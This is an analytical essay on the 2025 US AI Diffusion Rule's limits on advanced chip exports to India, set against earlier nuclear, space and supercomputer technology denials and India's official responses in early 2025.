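# India's Response to Its Second-Tier Placement under the 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule

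## What the rule allowed India to buy, and why India was in the second tier

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US regulation that limited how much advanced AI hardware most countries could buy. The Commerce Department issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, as the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies in the first tier kept nearly unrestricted access to American AI chips. Countries in the second, including India, could import only up to fixed amounts or on American conditions. Those in the third, which were under a US arms embargo, stayed shut out. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but days before the deadline the department, by then under Donald Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's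 client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

For decades before the rule, foreign governments refused to sell India nuclear, space, defence and computing technology, a practice Indians call technology denial. Whether India's place in the second tier was more of the same depends on what the rule would have let India buy, and its best-known figure, a cap of 50,000 chips, is a poor guide to that.

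### How chips became a diplomatic matter

An advanced AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple multiplications in parallel. Developers need these chips to run AI models and, in much larger concentrations, to train new ones. The text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), explains why the Bureau, the Commerce Department's export control office, focused on hardware. Training means feeding a model large quantities of data while adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. For the most advanced models, this takes thousands of chips working together for months. A thief can copy finished weights instantly, but producing them requires the chips. So a government that controls chip sales has some control over who can build the most capable models.

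The United States first used that control against China, in October 2022. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025, Carnegie Endowment) describes how the United States then extended it to other countries. American officials worried that Chinese companies were renting computing power abroad, or building data centres through shell companies in countries that could still import chips. In 2023 they began to require licences for sales to several more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati technology company G42 got its Nvidia chips only after months of negotiation, during which it sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner.

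Washington was pleased that a wavering partner had moved closer, but not with how much work it had taken. The rule was an attempt to get the same concessions from many countries at once. It also had to reconcile what Winter-Levy describes as conflicting aims, to sell American AI widely enough that other countries do not turn to China and to keep the largest concentrations of chips in the United States and among its closest allies. The licence requirement was new for India, which the controls of 2022 and 2023 had not covered.

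### The tiers and the unit of account

Tier one consisted of the United States and 18 others. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Tier three consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which the law firm Covington lists in full. The most relevant here are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Tier two was every other country. India was in it because it was on neither of the other lists, not because a clause assigned it there.

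The rule set its limits in total processing power, or TPP (the regulations mostly write "performance"), rather than in numbers of chips. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, does a little under 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which makes nearly 16,000 TPP. The Bureau's allocations work out to 15,825 TPP per H100, and dividing by that figure converts any limit in the rule to H100-equivalents.

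Four routes were open to chips bound for India.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit in TPP | Limit in H100-equivalents | Counts against the country cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary export licence | Any buyer in India | 790,000,000 for the whole country, 2025 to 2027 | About 50,000, or 100,000 with an intergovernmental agreement | Yes |
| National validated end user | Each approved company | 1,582,500,000 by the end of 2025; 4,272,750,000 by the end of 2026; 5,064,000,000 in 2027 | 100,000; 270,000; 320,000 | No |
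| Small-order exemption | Each buyer, each year | 26,900,000 | About 1,700 | No |
| Universal validated end user | Each approved company from a tier-one country | 7% of the company's own total in any one tier-two country | Depends on the company | No |

### The country cap

Under the first route, which was the default, a seller applied for a licence to ship chips to an Indian buyer. The Bureau would presume in favour of approval until it had licensed 790 million TPP to India, and would refuse after that. The allowance was a single total for three years, so if Indian buyers used it up in 2025, they would get nothing more by this route until after 2027. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count towards the total, and chips that broke or left the country no longer counted.

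A company also could not reserve a share of the allowance by applying early. Each application had to include a purchase order for the actual quantity, and a licence generally lapsed after a year. Sahu and Rao (2025) pointed out in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*, a guide from the Indian think tank Takshashila, that licences would be granted on a first-come, first-served basis. They thought this suited urgent projects but made long-term planning harder.

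Every tier-two country had the same cap, "be it India or the Solomon Islands", as the law firm ArentFox Schiff put it in its note *The Parting Blow*. The firm expected a compliance nightmare. A uniform cap has administrative appeal, but it gave India, with some 1.4 billion people, the same allowance as a country of fewer than a million.

A government could double its allowance, from 50,000 chips to 100,000, by giving Washington assurances. The White House fact sheet that accompanied the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes these as arrangements that align a country's export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States.

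### Indian companies with validated status

India also had a second route to chips, beyond its cap of 50,000. A company that owned the chips in a data centre could apply to become a national validated end user, and the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments would vet it. Once approved, it needed no further licences and had its own allowance. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its answers to common questions, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), that chips sold to such a company did not count against the country's cap. The number of approved companies was not fixed either. Three in India could together have held 960,000 H100-equivalents in 2027, about nineteen times the cap. Sahu and Rao therefore treat this route, rather than the cap, as central to Indian procurement.

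The Bureau estimated how large a cluster of chips a developer would need to train the most advanced models in each quarter, and deliberately set the allowance about 12 months, or one generation, behind that estimate. An Indian company could therefore build a large cluster under the allowance, but not quite one large enough to train the most advanced models of the time.

It also came with conditions, which are set out in the regulatory text (AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) is an archived copy). The company's data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the security standard that the US government applies to its own most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. The company had to keep China and other tier-three countries out of its supply chain for advanced chips and networking equipment. It could have no ties, including joint research,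 to military or military-intelligence end users as US export law defines them. Twice a year it had to report its chips and a list of its customers to the US government. It also had to show that it could prove the chips were still in India, for instance by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby secure servers, and to open its records to American officials, on site if they asked. Some of the technical standards had a later deadline, 15 January 2026.

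Sahu and Rao expected the security standard, which was routine for the large American cloud companies, to strain smaller Indian operators. They also considered the supply-chain condition difficult because other parts of Indian industry still depended on Chinese suppliers.

The rule also limited what an approved company could do with its chips. The company could not, without American permission, train a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) in India if the training took more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that no model had crossed when the rule came out. It also could not store the weights of such a model, made by someone else, in a data centre that an Indian company owned and ran. Models with published weights were exempt, and the threshold was to rise as those models improved. Indians could still use the most advanced American models over the internet.

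The rule is inconsistent on whether India's government had to sign something before an Indian company could be approved. Under one passage, Washington "may" seek assurances from the host government before it approves a company. Another makes an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility, and adds that the company may lose its status if either side withdraws. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, takes the softer reading, that applicants were strongly encouraged to secure an assurance first. Sahu and Rao thought it implausible that any Indian company would get approval without one, given how much computing power was at stake. I think their view holds up under both passages, because the stricter wording makes them right and the looser wording still allowed the departments vetting applications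 to insist on an assurance.

### Small orders and American clouds

The exemption for small orders let any Indian buyer import about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. The seller had to ship directly, without a distributor, and notify the Bureau. Companies with the same ultimate parent shared one allowance. The White House presented the exemption as a concession to university laboratories, but thirty unrelated Indian companies using it in full would have imported more computing power in one year than the country cap allowed in three. The Bureau was mainly concerned about concentrated computing power, however, and these companies could not easily have put theirs in one place.

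India's remaining route to chips was through the hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A company headquartered in a tier-one country could apply for universal validated status, a single approval to build data centres almost anywhere outside tier three. It could put at most a quarter of its total AI computing power outside tier one and at most 7% in any single tier-two country, and an American company had to keep at least half in the United States. A hyperscaler that owned the equivalent of two million H100s could have installed 140,000 of them in India, nearly three times the country cap, and none would have counted against that cap. The White House expected the 7% to come to hundreds of thousands of chips for a typical large company.

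Indian customers could rent that capacity, but an American company would own the chips. Renting did not avoid the limit on training either, because a validated company needed permission to train a closed model above the threshold for a customer from outside tier one. CSIS argues that the rule would in practice have pushed tier-two countries towards American clouds, because the hyperscalers already met most of the security conditions and could expect approval sooner, while a local data centre owner with loans to service could not afford to wait. Winter-Levy reports that making American cloud providers the gatekeepers was part of the plan. Together, the four routes allowed a good deal more computing power to be located in India than Indians could own without asking permission.

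(The regulatory text does name India once in connection with purchases, beside China, as a destination eligible for a "general" validated status that dates from 2007. Sahu and Rao mention it as a possible further route but could not tell how it would have fitted with the new limits.)

### What happens to the cap when the chips improve

Because the limits were set in TPP, a buyer who wanted newer chips got fewer of them. In 2025 Nvidia was replacing the H100 with the B200, which has about 2.27 times the TPP, so by CSIS's conversion 50,000 H100s come to about 21,988 B200s. If an Indian company ordered 10,000 B200s under an ordinary licence, the order would use up about 22,700 H100-equivalents, or 46% of everything India could license for three years. If a second company placed the same order, the whole country could license fewer than 2,000 more B200s until after 2027.

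CSIS describes this as a cap that shrinks to 13,193 of the newer GB300s and then, by extrapolation, to about 6,400 of the chips that might be on sale in 2027. I would not describe it that way, and the rule's critics in India did not need to.

As chips grew more powerful, the country cap would cover fewer of them but the same total computing power. India would still fall further behind the leaders, because the cap was fixed until the end of 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security observed that leading developers were multiplying the scale of their training every year. The allowance for validated companies, unlike the country cap, rose each quarter.

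### Why India was not in tier one

The US government's stated reasons are brief and general. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives two criteria for tier one. The country's government must have taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies, and the country must have an "ecosystem" in which firms will use advanced AI to further the security and foreign policy interests the United States shares with its allies. The White House fact sheet makes the same two points. Neither passage explains why any particular country missed the list, and neither mentions India.

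Any more specific explanation is inference. *Why did US exclude India from unrestricted access to AI chips?*, a Voice of America report by Seth, has the fullest collection of explanations, gathered from analysts in the week of the rule's release. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, thought India's relationship with Russia put it outside the safest category. Scott Jones of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, cited recent reports accusing a few Indian companies of aiding Russia's war in Ukraine. He also mentioned a perception that India has weaker technology controls than some of the 18. Sahu and Rao raise the related worry that chips might reach Russia through Indian firms, but they present it as something that could bring further restrictions later, not as the reason for the placement. Harithas, writing for CSIS, also cites India's legacy of nonalignment,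 its long practice of staying out of military blocs.

India's ties to Russia may have been enough to keep it out of the first tier, but ties to Russia cannot explain the second tier as a whole. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were also in the second tier, and few governments are more hostile to Moscow. So were Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Greece and Portugal. Harithas infers from the Polish and Baltic cases that being a US ally was not sufficient, and that Washington also unofficially required export enforcement that closely resembled its own. That fits the first of the Bureau's stated criteria and could explain the placement of both India and Poland. Doubts about enforcement are therefore the best supported of the three reasons, though this is still a guess about Washington's motives.

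India may also have been placed in tier two simply by default. Countries had to qualify for tier one, and the rest shared a category that, as CSIS notes, included India, Switzerland and Yemen. Richard Rossow, who follows India at CSIS, did not take the placement as final and told Seth he imagined India would be on the short list for exemptions above the standard cap.

Indians could object to the rule on four grounds, which call for different remedies. The objection to rank is that Washington placed India below countries India regards as its equals, and only a move to tier one would resolve it. The objection to quantity is that the permitted number of chips was too small, which a higher cap would fix even if India stayed in tier two. The objection to uncertainty is that access depended on licences, validations and agreements that Washington could change without warning, so even a generous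 allowance was hard to plan around. The objection of principle is that no state has the right to ration a general technology among other states, and it would apply even if India had been in tier one from the start.

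## Nuclear, space and computing technology denied to India before 2025

Indians had raised similar objections before, over access to reactors, computers and rocket engines. The oldest dispute is about a treaty that, like the AI Diffusion Rule, sorts countries into classes.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met that test. Any other country could join only by promising never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepting international inspection of all its peaceful nuclear work. The five nuclear-weapon states undertook to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament,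 with no deadline.

A country outside the five could not change its class because the cutoff date had already passed. Moving the date would require an amendment, which any of the five can veto. China, which had fought a border war with India in 1962, qualified as one of the five because it first tested a bomb in 1964, and it could help keep India out. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in May 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

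India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Its public case appears in a top-secret 1968 note by its negotiator M.A. Husain, *NPT and Security Assurances*. India called the treaty discriminatory because it let the five nuclear-weapon states keep enlarging their arsenals, did not commit them firmly enough to disarmament, hampered peaceful nuclear work elsewhere and sent inspectors only to countries without nuclear weapons. India's use of the word "apartheid" for nuclear restrictions dates from these negotiations. The United States had offered to carry out peaceful nuclear explosions for other countries on commercial terms, and Husain called such proposals "atomic apartheid", according to *NPT@50*, an archival study by IDSA, a defence institute in New Delhi.

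Husain privately advised the government to keep complaining about the five powers' growing arsenals but to recognise that its posture was "purely tactical" and not very convincing. He also advised against dwelling on the Chinese threat, since the great powers might respond with security guarantees and remove India's reason for staying out of the treaty. P.N. Haksar, the prime minister's secretary, opened the delegation's instructions, *Instructions to India’s Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1968), by telling it to judge the treaty by India's own interests. IDSA concludes that the government had decided to refuse before the superpowers tabled their joint draft, partly to keep open the option of building a bomb. When the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, India was among the 21 countries that abstained.

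The objection of principle was genuine. Husain thought the treaty's weak connection to disarmament was a real fault. But the government used the objection to defend a decision it had also made for other reasons, so Indian complaints of discrimination are an unreliable guide to what the government minds most.

### The suppliers' response to the 1974 test

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device and described the test as peaceful. Canada had supplied the research reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water, both for peaceful use (Goswami, *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, Takshashila, February 2026).

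Some supplier countries were already coordinating their sales through the Zangger Committee, which they had formed in 1971. The committee drew up a list of items that countries outside the treaty could import only under inspection, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. After the Indian test, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger authorised secret talks on a stronger body, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*. The talks led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its guidelines in 1978. In 1992 the group began requiring buyers, as a general condition of supply, to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India would not accept that while it had a weapons programme, so it was largely shut out of the world market for reactors and fuel.

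### Jaswant Singh's "Against Nuclear Apartheid"

India tested five more nuclear devices in May 1998. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee who became foreign minister that December, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, an article in the American journal *Foreign Affairs* (Singh, 1998). He argued that the five established nuclear powers kept their weapons because they believed the weapons deterred attack, and that if deterrence worked for them, it should work for India too.

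Singh thought India could have kept its nuclear capability undeclared for as long as the world regarded nuclear weapons as temporary. In his view, the 1995 extension ended that possibility by making the five arsenals permanently legitimate. A year later, negotiators of a treaty banning all nuclear tests included a clause that prevented it from taking effect without India and 43 other named countries. Singh considered this coercion. Meanwhile, he wrote, China was helping Pakistan with nuclear weapons and missiles, and Washington was unable or unwilling to stop it.

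Singh's title phrase refers to protection as much as to weapons. He described a club of countries from Vancouver to Vladivostok that either had nuclear weapons or were protected by another country's. The American nuclear umbrella also covered Japan, South Korea and Australasia. Only Africa and southern Asia were left out, and he called these unequal standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". He would accept either universal disarmament or equal security for all. He argued that India had armed itself because the five recognised nuclear powers would not disarm, and that being a nuclear-weapon state was not "a status for others to grant".

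Any country with a nuclear-armed neighbour and no protector could use this argument, most obviously Pakistan, which Singh did not want. To set India apart, he cited its restraint in the 24 years between its tests, and he offered a moratorium on further testing and talks on ending the production of bomb material. These are good reasons to admit India to the privileged class of states, but they don't show that the class shouldn't exist. Although the essay's title objects to the class on principle, much of its case is an objection to India's rank.

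### The Cray supercomputers

In the 1980s India asked to buy a Cray XMP-24, an American supercomputer with two processors, saying it was for monsoon research. The US government considered the machine too advanced to sell to India for security reasons. In October 1987 the two governments settled on the single-processor XMP-14 for $20 million, the Los Angeles Times reported in *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. Indian ministers told Parliament that the smaller machine met India's needs and that its processor was identical to those in the XMP-24, according to the record of the upper house (Rajya Sabha, 1987).

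The machine stayed under direct American guard at a Delhi weather centre until 1994, and Washington barred its use for space and nuclear research, according to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996). The staff apparently enforced such limits. Indian newspapers complained in 1992 that the staff had turned away engineers who wanted to run calculations for a fighter aircraft and for missiles, according to the Washington Post report *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993).

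A second sale, to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, fell through. Cray built the $10 million computer, but American officials argued for two years over how to make sure nobody used it to design nuclear weapons. India gave up in December 1992. By the following March, engineers at Cray's Wisconsin factory were using the computer to test spare parts. Washington had never refused the sale, so this was an early case of the kind of uncertainty that drew objections to the 2025 rule.

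India also built its own supercomputer. The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) started work in August 1988 with a three-year budget of 375 million rupees (about $12 million), according to a report from UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency. Its target was 1,000 megaflops, or a billion calculations a second, when the large computers already in India managed fewer than 10 megaflops. C-DAC produced PARAM within three years. Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) reports that the work took 300 person-years and cost 370 million rupees, while one advanced Cray cost up to 300 million. PARAM linked up to 256 small, widely available computers and sold for about $350,000. By 1993 the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India never received, though Auerbach adds that it was far weaker than Cray's best.

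India pursued imported and domestic supercomputers at the same time. It had signed the contract for its first Cray by 11 August 1988, as a minister told the Rajya Sabha (1988), and it set out to build its own supercomputer that same month. C-DAC also finished PARAM before the Bangalore sale collapsed. The restrictions helped to motivate the project, but India did not build PARAM as a substitute for a Cray that America had refused it, as the popular account claims.

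PARAM's speed was also partly theoretical, because buyers had to adapt their own programs to it. Lokesh Bhasin, a former C-DAC engineer who had moved to Cray's parent company, told Martin and Raghuram that PARAM gave inexact and unstable results on a weather program that the Cray ran well. C-DAC's director, Vijay Bhatkar, replied that the program had been written for a Cray and that PARAM had still met the benchmarks. Both men had an interest in the dispute, so the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre's plans are better evidence. The centre had built its own supercomputer because of the American restrictions, but by 1996 it was planning to buy a Cray. Its head of computing said that its own machines would need modifying for high-speed jobs.

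Americans disagreed about whether the policy had worked. Gary Milhollin, who ran a Washington group opposed to nuclear proliferation, told Auerbach that the controls had been vindicated because India had to build its own computer. He compared the Cray to an assault rifle and India's machine to a pistol. Cray's director of trade affairs complained that the US government had created a competitor. Both may have been right, since India lost access to the most powerful machines but learned to make cheaper ones.

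### The Russian cryogenic engine

A cryogenic rocket engine burns gases chilled into liquids, usually hydrogen and oxygen. It gets more thrust from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical engines, which matters for lifting heavy communications satellites into high orbits. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) had a team of seven studying the technology in 1971, according to Frontline. In 1986, ISRO began developing a rocket to use such an engine, then dropped its own programme in favour of a foreign partnership, The Wire Science reports.

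Under the 1991 contract, Glavkosmos, the Soviet space agency, would supply India with two engines and the technology and training to make more. The Los Angeles Times (1993) put the deal at about $350 million. The United States objected under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier countries to limit the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. In a May 1992 statement, available online from the Federation of American Scientists, the US government said that all the regime's members considered the sale inconsistent with its guidelines and that American law therefore required sanctions. That month it barred both space agencies from buying American equipment or selling anything in the United States.

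India said that the engines were for launching satellites. The Wire Science finds the American fear that they were meant for missiles implausible, because a missile has to be ready at short notice and a cryogenic rocket takes days to fuel and load. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Indo-Russian Space Deal Draws US Ire*, former Indian foreign secretary S.K. Singh objected on principle, asking what right the Americans had to keep missiles and deny them to everyone else. The sanctions should not have surprised ISRO, because one of its own officials, S. Chandrashekar, had warned that the deal plainly broke the guidelines and that the Soviet Union was too weak to resist American pressure. He later said that nobody would listen, in an interview quoted in The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026).

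In 1993 the Clinton administration threatened Russia with further sanctions and offered it the prospect of billions of dollars in space contracts. Russia dropped its plan to transfer rocket engine technology to India and sold it seven finished engines instead. The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India* reports that an Indian minister told Parliament the sale was "without transfer of technology", although some ISRO scientists claimed they already had the drawings.

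ISRO resumed developing its own engine. Its new rocket first flew in 2001 with a Russian engine. The first flight with an Indian engine failed in April 2010, and a flight with one succeeded in January 2014, about twenty years after Russia withdrew the technology. According to FlightGlobal, the whole rocket, not just the engine, took almost half of India's $330 million space budget for 1995–96.

### Did denial make India self-reliant?

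Many Indians conclude from this history that denial made their country self-reliant. Goswami partly agrees. He argues that denial works when a few cooperating countries control the supply and the target can neither make the technology nor find another seller. India had capable scientists and some outside help, so it eventually got reactors, bombs, rockets and computers. He says the 2008 civil nuclear agreement "basically admitted defeat" for the policy of isolating India.

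According to the same study, India took decades to master the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of processes from uranium to spent fuel, and spent more time and money than it would have with outside help. ISRO had to reinvent components that foreign companies already sold. These efforts succeeded in the sense that India eventually developed the technology, which is a generous standard for a country that wanted electricity and satellites in the meantime.

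The engine case also weakens one part of Goswami's explanation, which credits India's resilience in space partly to help from Russia and others outside the missile regime. Russia withdrew the most valuable part of that help once Washington made doing so worthwhile, so its reliability as a supplier depended on its relations with the United States.

The popular lesson is weakest in computing. Goswami dates the American curbs to the 1998 tests, a decade too late, and concedes that India is still far from a leader. In 2015 the government began a National Supercomputing Mission with 45 billion rupees for seven years, according to the Rajya Sabha (2025). Goswami counts 37 machines deployed since then, with about half their content made in India. The highest-ranked, AIRAWAT, runs on Nvidia chips. It entered the world rankings at 75th and had fallen to 188th by November 2025. PARAM had also depended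 on imported processors, which anyone could buy. India got around the Cray controls by cleverly assembling ordinary parts, but that method is of little use against a rule that rations the parts.

Denial may have protected Indian engineers from foreign competition, much as a tariff would. ISRO gave up its own programme when it thought it could buy the technology, and resumed it when it could not. C.K. Raju, a former C-DAC scientist, feared in 1996 that Indian laboratories would neglect their own machines once they had Crays, and that the United States would then refuse to sell them the next model. Even so, India did not necessarily gain overall, because denial also hurt the laboratories and industries that needed the technology.

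### The civil nuclear agreement and its limits

India's government spent three years negotiating a way out of the ban on nuclear trade, which suggests that denial had not made the country self-sufficient in nuclear power. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that they would seek to change the national and international rules that barred nuclear trade with India. Perkovich (2010) notes in *Global Implications of the U.S.-India Deal* that the United States had spent thirty years helping to build those rules. India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors and continue its moratorium on nuclear testing. It kept its weapons and did not sign the NPT. In September 2008 the 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from their rules but kept them for everyone else. Perkovich reports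 that many governments feared the precedent.

Ordinary technology trade also became easier. *U.S.-India Tech Partnership Through the Lens of U.S. Export Controls* (Bhandari, 2024) reports that the share of US exports to India that needed a licence fell from 25% in 1999 to 0.1% in 2008. Bhandari credits the 2005 agreement, which also led Washington to take ISRO off the Entity List. But starting from 1999 exaggerates the agreement's effect, because India was then under the sanctions that followed its 1998 nuclear tests, and Bush lifted most of those sanctions in 2001.

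In 2018 the United States gave India its most favoured licensing status, Strategic Trade Authorization Tier 1, which lets companies ship many sensitive goods without individual licences. The status mattered more as a sign of India's standing than for trade. Exports under it came to about $7.7 million in 2022, out of a total of about $47 billion. Bhandari suggests that the complexity of the rules discourages companies and that some never apply for licences because they expect a refusal, which would partly explain the low share of exports under licence. The status also did not guarantee a place in the AI Diffusion Rule's first tier, since Poland, Switzerland and the Baltic states had it and were placed in the second tier too.

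India also remains outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It applied to join in 2016, but the group admits members by consensus, and China insisted that new members belong to the NPT. India can therefore buy from the group's members under an exemption, but has no vote on whether the exemption continues. The Missile Technology Control Regime, whose guidelines had blocked India from getting the Russian technology, admitted India in 2016.

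The United States was still lifting nuclear restrictions on India when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule. On 6 January 2025 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, promised in Delhi to remove remaining obstacles to civil nuclear cooperation. On 13 January the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule, which placed a new restriction on India. Two days later the bureau removed three Indian nuclear bodies from the Entity List: the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, the Indira Gandhi Centre for Atomic Research and Indian Rare Earths. This came more than sixteen years after the Nuclear Suppliers Group granted India an exemption. The two decisions were compatible, since the removals applied to three organisations and the rule to whole countries.

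### Three strategies

Over these decades India refused to join a nonproliferation regime it considered unjust, developed its own versions of technology it was denied, and bargained for exceptions to rules it could not change. It often combined these approaches, ordering a Cray supercomputer while founding C-DAC, flying Russian rocket engines while developing its own, and winning the Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption without ever signing the NPT.

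Refusal suits an objection of principle, but it left India largely shut out of nuclear trade for 34 years. Building at home makes a country less dependent on uncertain foreign licences if it has time to wait, and the wait ranged from three years for PARAM to about twenty for the engine. The AI Diffusion Rule's country cap covered only three years, and the industry replaces its chips faster than that. Bargaining can bring a higher rank or a larger quantity within a few years, but it requires accepting Washington's authority to grant exceptions. Bargaining had also produced India's most recent successes, so by January 2025 Indian diplomats had good reason to try it first.

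## What the Indian government said and did in early 2025

On 16 January 2025, three days after the rule came out, unnamed Indian officials told the Press Trust of India, a news agency, that several ministries were looking into it, including the Ministry of Commerce and Industry and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. "We are evaluating the impact," they said in the agency's story, which The Week ran as *India evaluating impact of proposed US restriction on AI chip export Sources* (2025). They raised no objection. The agency described the rule as a proposal, although the US Commerce Department had already issued it and set a compliance date.

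Around the time of Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January, another unnamed official told the Economic Times that India would take up the rule through the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET), a US-India partnership that national security adviser Ajit Doval led on the Indian side. The electronics ministry (MeitY) had already sent its analysis and concerns to Doval's office. The official called the rule "not an immediate crisis" but said it was important to raise it, according to Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India’s AI Mission?*.

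That is a vague objection. If the trouble was not immediate, it was presumably a later shortage of chips or difficulty with licences. An official offended by India's rank would have had no reason to wait, because India was already below Italy and New Zealand on the day the rule appeared.

### Vaishnaw's announcements

During these weeks Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT, made announcements about how much computing power India would soon have. It was to come through the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year government programme with a budget of about $1.25 billion, roughly 40% of it for computing. The mission's target was at least 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors most AI developers use. Rather than buying chips itself, the government approves private cloud companies to offer their GPUs at an agreed hourly price, and pays up to 40% of the cost for users such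 as start-ups and universities.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Vaishnaw told CNBC-TV18 that India was exploring a GPU of its own within three to five years. He also repeated the target of 10,000 GPUs and admitted that much work remained. The summary of the interview in Storyboard18 (2025) includes no comment from him on the American rule. On 30 January he announced that the mission had signed up about 19,000 GPUs, nearly double the target (Outlook Business, *IndiaAI Mission Empanels About 19,000 GPUs, Plans to Develop 6-8 LLMs*).

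He gave more detail on 4 February at a public discussion of the budget organised by two Indian news magazines. He said India had three options for its own GPU, all of which built on an existing open-source or licensed design. He expected an Indian AI model within ten months. He mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had trained a strong model cheaply, and said Indian researchers were studying some of the papers behind its methods. DeepSeek had worked under much tighter American controls than India faced, but Daily Excelsior's *India may get own GPU in 3-5 years* (2025) does not report him making that comparison.

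MeitY's *India's AI Revolution* (2025), a government backgrounder dated 6 March, is similarly confident in tone. It puts the mission's capacity at 18,693 GPUs, nearly nine times what DeepSeek had and about two-thirds of what ChatGPT ran on. The DeepSeek comparison is generous to India, because DeepSeek had reported training one model on about 2,000 chips working together, while India's were spread across ten companies' data centres. The stated purpose of the Indian GPU is to reduce reliance on imported technology, but the backgrounder does not name any country that might withhold it.

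Also on 6 March, at an event for the mission's first anniversary, Vaishnaw promised to add computing power every quarter (Outlook Business' *India to Have Own GPUs in 3 to 4 Years*). India would have to import nearly all of it, and companies had two months left before the rule took effect.

### Answers in Parliament

Members of Parliament had several chances to ask about the rule, and their questions became more pointed as the year went on.

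On 7 February Vaishnaw answered a question in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, about the state of AI hardware and the delivery of the 10,000 GPUs. His written statement, MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025), does not mention American controls. On 13 February, the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi met Trump in Washington, the junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, answered another question, about technological competition between the United States and China. In his reply, the Ministry of External Affairs' *India's Position Amongst Global Technological Competitors* (2025), he said the government saw that competition as "an opportunity" and praised iCET. He came closest to discussing American controls when he listed "addressing regulatory restrictions" among the aims of India's partnership with the United States. Neither question mentioned the rule, so little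 can be concluded from its absence in the answers.

A month later Praniti Shinde and Kalyan Kale, members of the lower house, the Lok Sabha, from the opposition Congress party, asked whether the government had assessed how American restrictions on AI chips would affect India's AI development, its access to GPUs and the price it paid for them. They also asked for the reasons if it had not, and how it planned to reduce the risks from foreign regulation. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister at MeitY, gave a single answer to all six parts of their question on 12 March. He described the mission, the subsidies for semiconductor factories and chip design, and agreements with Meta, IBM and Microsoft. He did not say in MeitY's *एआई चिपों पर अमरीकी निर्यात प्रतिबंधों का प्रभाव* (2025) ("Impact of American export restrictions on AI chips") whether an assessment existed. In January, however, the unnamed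 official had told the Economic Times that MeitY and the national security adviser had already made one.

Prasada's answer also gave a lower total of 14,517 GPUs, from the companies the mission had approved. In February Vaishnaw had told the upper house that bidders who met the technical requirements were offering 18,693, and MeitY was still using that number six days before Prasada's answer. The larger number seems to have counted GPUs that bidders had offered, not ones that users could rent.

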